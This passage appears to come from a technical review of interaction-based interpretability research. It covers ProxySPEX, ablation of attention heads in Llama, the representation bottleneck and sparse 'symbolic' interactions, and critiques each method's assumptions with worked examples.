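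A decision tree for AND can split on head 1 first and, if that head is intact, on head 2. The second split gives coefficients of 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for {2}. Combining this branch with the one where head 1 is ablated, whose output is always 0, gives 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each head and 1/4 for the pair, as in the earlier table.

On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell less, by factors of about three and five, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the fitted trees well.

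Trees also allow more freedom in the choice of masks. Someone studying the intact model could fit trees to masks that keep 90% of the components and calculate the coefficients in the same way, although the result would be reliable only near the intact model. SPEX does not allow this because its decoding depends on the masks it specifies.

### The hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it also assumes that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Trees are good at finding such interactions because they add one component at a time.

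To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues listed the sets with the largest coefficients that SPEX had found. For each set, they calculated the share of its direct subsets (those with one member removed) that were also on the list. The average share is the direct subset rate. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and 1/2, and the rate is 7/8. Across 20 examples each of film reviews and image captions, the rate stayed above 80%.

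This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because the direct subset rate counts the empty set as 1 by convention, and also counts every single component as 1 if the empty set is on the list. In MAJORITY, the empty set, the three heads and the triple have non-zero coefficients, while all pairs have 0. The rate is therefore 4/5, even though the only interaction, the triple, has none of its direct subsets on the list. A rate for sets of two or more components would be more informative. The two tasks also concern input features, so they do not show that attention heads interact hierarchically.

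The trees can sometimes succeed despite a missing subset. They can learn MAJORITY because each head has an effect on average, so the first split already reduces the error. They do poorly when no single split reduces the error. Suppose the score is 1 if exactly one of two heads is intact and 0 otherwise. The average score is 1/2 whether head 1 is intact or ablated, and the same is true of head 2, so splitting on either one first does not reduce a greedy tree's error. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function made of ten five-way Fourier terms and no smaller ones.

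### Attention heads in Llama

The earlier Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results came from ProxySPEX. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each game had 96 heads as players. The score was accuracy on 120 US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each group, they ran 5,000 random ablations, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

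They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. They compared this with LASSO, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and with the best of 5,000 random choices. On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX had the highest accuracy at all three levels. This is evidence that the interactions helped to predict which heads could be removed. However, an accuracy of 60% on 111 questions has a standard error of almost 5 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

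Within-layer interactions had a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, and part of that share may come from the ablation procedure. After setting heads to zero, the researchers multiplied the layer's combined output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept. If a layer had only two heads, each adding 1 to the score, the score would be 2 with both intact. With one intact, the rescaling would double its output, so the score would still be 2. The heads would look like an OR even though they work independently. With 32 heads, the effect on each pair is much smaller, but the rescaling directly links only heads in the same layer. The researchers rescaled all three groups of layers, so rescaling alone does not explain why the share grew with depth.

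### An additive method with fewer runs

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether interactions are needed to find the heads behind a particular skill. They ablated random sets of heads, measured accuracy and fitted a LASSO with one coefficient per head, treating all interactions as noise. They balanced the sets so that each head was ablated about equally often.

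They compared this method with ProxySPEX on Llama-3.1-8B, using GSM8K problems to find the five most important heads for mathematics. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating those heads.

| Method | Heads searched | Runs | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Additive method | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
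| Additive method | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The additive method did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer runs and a search space more than ten times as large. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used for each group of layers. It did have one advantage, because its search covered only layers 14–16, which contain the two most important heads, 15.13 and 16.21. Ablating just these two lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Chance may also have affected the near tie. Elsewhere in the paper, the additive method with 300 runs lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 52.4 points over three random seeds.

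A method can do well on the test by finding heads that matter individually, so the test does not show that interactions are small. Another comparison in the paper suggests they can be large. Bair and colleagues looked for heads involved in swearing by ablating each head once from the intact model, and separately by repeating the whole search after each removal.

| Search for five heads | Runs | Change in swearing score |
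|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, from the intact model | 1,024 | −59.9 |
| One head at a time, repeated after each removal | 5,120 | −87.5 |
| Additive method | 200 | −85.4 |

The repeated search found a more damaging set, which suggests that the effects of some heads depend on which others are ablated. The additive method did nearly as well as the repeated search because each coefficient averages a head's effect over many combinations of other ablated heads. The additive method can therefore detect some heads that seem unimportant in the intact model, but it does not show which heads they interact with.

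Detection depends on how many heads the masks leave intact. If each head stays intact with probability 0.9, the expected coefficient has size 0.9 for a head in an AND but only 0.1 for a head in an OR. With few runs, noise could easily hide the smaller coefficient.

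## Interaction order, the representation bottleneck and generalization

"Order" has two meanings in work on interactions. It usually means the number of players in the interacting set, so a triple has order three. Some researchers study only pairs, and use "order" for the number of other players that are intact during the measurement. To keep the two apart, call this second number the context size, s. The average second difference of a pair over all contexts of size s is

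I_s(i,j) = [1 / C(n−2, s)] · Σ_{S⊆N∖{i,j}, |S|=s} Δ_{i,j} v(S).

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, call this the multi-order interaction and write the size as m. At s = 0 it is the pair's dividend, and at s = n − 2 it is the second difference with everything else intact. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, so it is the plain average of the n − 1 layers:

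I_Sh({i,j}) = [1/(n−1)] · Σ_{s=0}^{n−2} I_s(i,j).

| Game | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | Shapley index of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | +1 | −1 | none | 0 |
| Any two of four heads are enough | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-head AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1/3 |
| Four-head OR | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |

The four-head AND and the four-head OR both have a dividend of order four, but a pair of heads in the AND interacts only when the other two heads are intact, and a pair in the OR only when the other two are ablated. If two heads of GPT-2 small formed an AND and the other 142 did nothing, the pair would have an interaction of 1 at every context size from 0 to 142. A strong interaction in a large context therefore does not mean that many players take part in it.

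If the layer for size s has weight 2(n − 1 − s)/[n(n − 1)], the layers and the dividends of single players also add up to the total score. With these weights, a pair's layers sum to its Shapley–Taylor score at k = 2. In MAJORITY the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so each pair scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

### Weak interactions in medium contexts

Deng and colleagues measured pairwise interactions in image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets) and in small networks for tabular data. For images, the players were 256 patches and the score was the log-odds of the correct category. They replaced missing patches with the average pixel value. For each context size, they averaged |I_s(i,j)| over pairs and images, then divided by the mean over all sizes.

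Interactions were usually strong when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the players were intact, and weak when about half were. Deng and colleagues call this the representation bottleneck and conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions of medium complexity. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in vision transformers, language models such as BERT, and classifiers of 3D point clouds. The pattern appeared early in training and persisted.

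However, the measure takes the absolute value only after averaging over contexts, so it also falls when opposite signs cancel. Suppose three heads form a MAJORITY in a model whose other heads do nothing. The third head belongs to a share s/(n − 2) of the contexts of size s, so for heads 1 and 2

I_s = 1 − 2s/(n − 2).

The absolute value is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, even though the two heads have a second difference of +1 or −1 in every context. Each end has only one context, so nothing can cancel there. Taking the absolute value within each context before averaging would distinguish weak interactions from variable ones.

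### The explanation from training gradients

Deng and colleagues explain the dip by splitting each training update into one part for every pair and context size. They assume that the gradient of a second difference averages zero over pairs and contexts and has the same variance everywhere. Averaging over C(n−2, s) contexts then shrinks the typical gradient by the square root of that number, which gives a learning strength proportional to

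(n − 1 − s) / [n(n − 1) · √C(n−2, s)].

With 12 players, there is one context of size 0 and one of size 10, but 252 of size 5. The learning strength at size 5 is 3% of its value for the empty context, and at size 10 it is 9%.

With n = 256 patches, the formula predicts a strength of almost zero for interactions of middle order. Deng and colleagues replaced n with a smaller number to match the measured curves, arguing that a network's features are redundant. Because this makes n adjustable, the match is weaker evidence for the formula. The formula also assumes that gradients in different contexts are uncorrelated, although contexts of the same size often share many players.

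A more serious problem is that the square root comes from averaging, which the measured strength also involves. If second differences varied at random between contexts, |I_s| would dip in the middle for any table of scores, including one from an untrained network. The similar curves therefore don't show that training causes the dip.

### Training networks to use other contexts

Two extra training losses test whether the pattern can change. Both use the quantity

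Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁),

where S₁ is a random subset of S₂ and the two contain shares r₁ and r₂ of the players. If players contribute independently and v(∅) = 0, the average score is proportional to the number of players and Δu is zero. What remains comes from pair interactions in contexts smaller than r₂n, with the most weight near r₁n. One loss trains the network to classify correctly from Δu, which strengthens those interactions. The other trains it to be as uncertain as possible when it classifies from Δu, which weakens them.

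Both losses shifted the pattern as intended. The table shows results for AlexNet on two image datasets. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Contexts favoured in training | Accuracy: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | Loss gap: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 88.5%, 56.0% | 0.58, 2.76 |
| Small | 87.0%, 58.7% | 0.38, 1.66 |
| Medium | 86.7%, 53.9% | not reported |
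| Large | 88.7%, 56.1% | 0.76, 2.88 |

The network that favours medium contexts is only slightly less accurate, so networks can learn and use such interactions when the training loss rewards them.

The 2025 paper takes the smaller loss gap as evidence that interactions in small contexts generalize better. The accuracies in the 2021 paper support this less strongly. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, favouring small contexts lowered the test loss from about 2.99 to 1.98, but accuracy fell slightly, from 56.2% to 55.6%. A network can lower its test loss by being less confident when it is wrong, and the second training loss explicitly discourages confidence.

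The differences in robustness were larger. On census data, small input changes designed to cause errors reduced a five-layer network's accuracy to 38% after normal training, 42% when training favoured small contexts and 7% when it favoured large ones.

### Conditions for sparse dividends

The remaining results use order in the usual sense, the size of the interacting set. Their central claim is that only a few dividends of a trained network are large. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a limit on the number of large dividends under three conditions:

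1. All dividends above some order M are zero.
2. The average score rises, or at least does not fall, as more players are left intact.
3. The average score does not fall too fast when players are masked. With a fraction f of the players intact, it is at least f^p of the full score, for some constant p. A corresponding limit applies between any two coalition sizes.

The proof works with averages. Let ū_s be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions of s players, and A_k the sum of all dividends of order k. A random coalition of s players contains a given set of k players with probability C(s, k)/C(n, k), so

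ū_s = Σ_k A_k · C(s, k)/C(n, k).

Limits on the averages therefore limit the sums A_k, which can grow no faster than roughly n^p. To bound the number of large dividends of order k, let η_k be |A_k| divided by the sum of the absolute values of all dividends of that order. At most |A_k|/(η_k·τ) of them can then reach a threshold τ in absolute value. If positive and negative dividends nearly cancel, η_k is close to zero and the bound is weak. The three conditions allow such cancellation, so the result depends on how much of it occurs in practice.

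Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, treating ten words in each sentence as players. They counted a dividend as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Large dividends out of 1,024 | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

They set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition excluded only the dividend of all ten. Sentences that violated the second condition also had few large dividends, between 43 and 80 on average, so the second condition is not necessary for sparsity.

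The paper also describes cases in which sparsity fails. Random noise in the scores affects every dividend, and a score that depends on whether the number of intact players is odd or even makes every dividend large. An OR of many players also has many dividends. With ten players it has 1,023, each of size 1, but only one damage dividend, that of the full set, so sparsity depends on the expansion as well as on the network.

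*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) replaces the first and third conditions with a limit on how abruptly the average score can bend as players are added. It then breaks each network's output into AND and OR interactions. Across image classifiers, a point-cloud network and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the average number of large interactions ranged from 10 to 79, out of 1,024 or 2,048. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs on masked inputs with an R² of 0.997. This result is partly due to the fitting procedure, which is designed to find a short description.

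### Two phases of training

*Two-Phase Dynamics* traced these interactions through training in networks for images, text and 3D point clouds, with ten players per input. Before training, medium-order interactions accounted for most of the total strength. During the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions weakened while low-order ones strengthened. During the second phase, interactions of progressively higher order reappeared.

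The initial peak mostly reflects how many sets there are of each size. Ten players form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so if every dividend is equally noisy, the total strength is greatest at order five. If the noise is in the scores instead, dividends of higher order are noisier and the peak moves to order six. In both cases, the peak is not evidence of anything the network has learned.

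*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* reports that the gap between training and test loss widens during the second phase. This is partly true by definition, because the paper defines the start of that phase as the epoch when the gap begins to grow. Test accuracy still improved during the second phase, and *Technical Report* (2025) likewise notes that test loss continues to fall before it levels off. Higher-order interactions therefore grow while the network is still getting better on new data.

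A later paper, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, derives the second phase from a regression model. It treats the interactions of the finished network as the target and assumes that training gradually removes noise from the network's detection of each interaction. The noise variance for a set of k players is 2^k·σ². If the regression contained only one interaction, of order k, the fitted value would be its final value divided by

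1 + 4^k·σ².

One factor of 2^k comes from the noise. The other arises because only one mask in 2^k leaves all k players intact, so the masks provide less evidence about larger sets.

| Noise σ² | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 91% |

Higher-order interactions thus return as the noise decreases. The calculated distributions matched those measured during training, but the researchers took the target interactions from the finished network and chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match. Decreasing noise could therefore produce the second phase, but the model doesn't establish that it does so in real training.

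### Do high-order interactions generalize less well?

To compare orders, *Two-Phase Dynamics* averaged the interactions of each image category over training images and over test images, then measured the overlap between the two averages. The overlap fell as order rose in all four networks tested. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports the same decline.

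Noise could contribute to the decline, because estimates of high-order dividends are less reliable even when the network treats training and test images alike. Measuring the overlap between two halves of the training set would show how much of the decline comes from noise.

Mislabelled images provide a more direct test, because a network can fit a wrong label only by memorizing something about that image. After training with 0.17% of the labels wrong, networks used interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled images than on the others. In a related test, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) compares the interactions of a well-trained network with those of the same network after the researchers push it toward overfitting.

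Zhang, Ren and Lou instead trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet. They counted an interaction as generalizable if it was large in both networks and had the same sign. More than 70% of the interaction strength at order one met this test, compared with 33% at order six. However, high-order interactions might also differ more between two networks trained on the *same* images from different random starting points. Without comparing such networks, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from overfitting to the training images.

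These papers share methods and often authors, so their agreement is not independent replication. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of both bottleneck papers, the sparsity proof, both studies of the two phases and the 2026 paper.

### Sparse dividends and "symbolic concepts"

The group describes the large interactions as symbolic concepts, or primitive patterns, that the network uses for inference. Support for this description has to come from sparsity and from finding the same interactions in different inputs and models. Exact reconstruction does not support it, because dividends reproduce any table of scores.

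Sparsity alone is not enough. Suppose a score depends only on how many of ten words are visible:

v(S) = (|S|/10)².

This game meets all three of Ren and colleagues' conditions. Each word has a dividend of 0.01, each pair has 0.02, and all larger sets have 0. That makes 55 non-zero dividends, about as many as in the language models above. But the score treats all words alike, so none of the 45 pairs represents a phrase or concept.

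Recurrence across inputs is better evidence, because the algebra does not guarantee it. In a face classifier with nine facial parts as players, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83% of the large interactions in an average image. For a motorbike classifier with nine object parts, the figure was 69%. But nine players form only nine singles and 36 pairs, so the top 100 could include all of them in both AND and OR form. A network could therefore rely on different pairs in every image and still have high coverage.

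The choice of players also affects the result. For the language models in the 2026 study, the researchers selected ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. For most of the image classifiers, they used the ten most active of 25 blocks in an early feature map and left the other 15 intact even when all players were masked. Treating a phrase as one player turns any interaction among its words into the effect of a single player, which lowers the interaction's order without changing the network.

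Results also depend on the replacement value, as they do for heads whose outputs are multiplied. If the score is the product of two inputs that both equal 3, replacing inputs with 0 gives a single nonzero dividend, 9 for the pair, so the score looks like a pure AND. Replacing them with 2 gives a dividend of 2 for each input and 1 for the pair, so the score looks mostly additive.

Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation or fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They still suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons because interactions transfer between models. Transfer shows that the models respond similarly to masked inputs, but they could do so through different internal mechanisms.

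### Order among ablated components

All of this evidence concerns input variables. The players were words, image patches or parts of objects, and even when researchers masked blocks of an early feature map, those blocks represented image regions. Ablation studies have measured interaction order in a few small sets of components. Pairwise interactions accounted for much of the non-additive effect among Ma and colleagues' autoencoder features, Erramilli's three groups of IOI heads and the ten rows of DNABERT-2. In the simulated fly's walking circuit, the three-way term was as large as the pairwise terms because the circuit needs all three interneurons. These studies use different scores and selection methods, so they do not establish a typical interaction order for components.

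The effect of context size is easier to investigate. The 1,024 coalitions that Aghilar and colleagues evaluated for ten IOI heads cover all nine context sizes for each of the 45 pairs. Calculating the interactions at each size would need no further ablation runs. It would show whether the dip at medium context sizes also occurs among attention heads and, if so, whether it comes from weak interactions or from cancellation.

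The sparsity proof may not carry over to components. Ren and colleagues justify their conditions partly by noting that classifiers often have to handle partly hidden inputs. Ordinary use does not remove attention heads, so there is less reason to expect a model to degrade gradually when an analyst ablates them. If a random half of GPT-2 small's 144 heads preserved only 1% of the score on average, Condition 3 would require p to be at least 6.6, and n^p would be about 2 × 10^14. A limit of that size would allow far more large interactions than anyone could measure.
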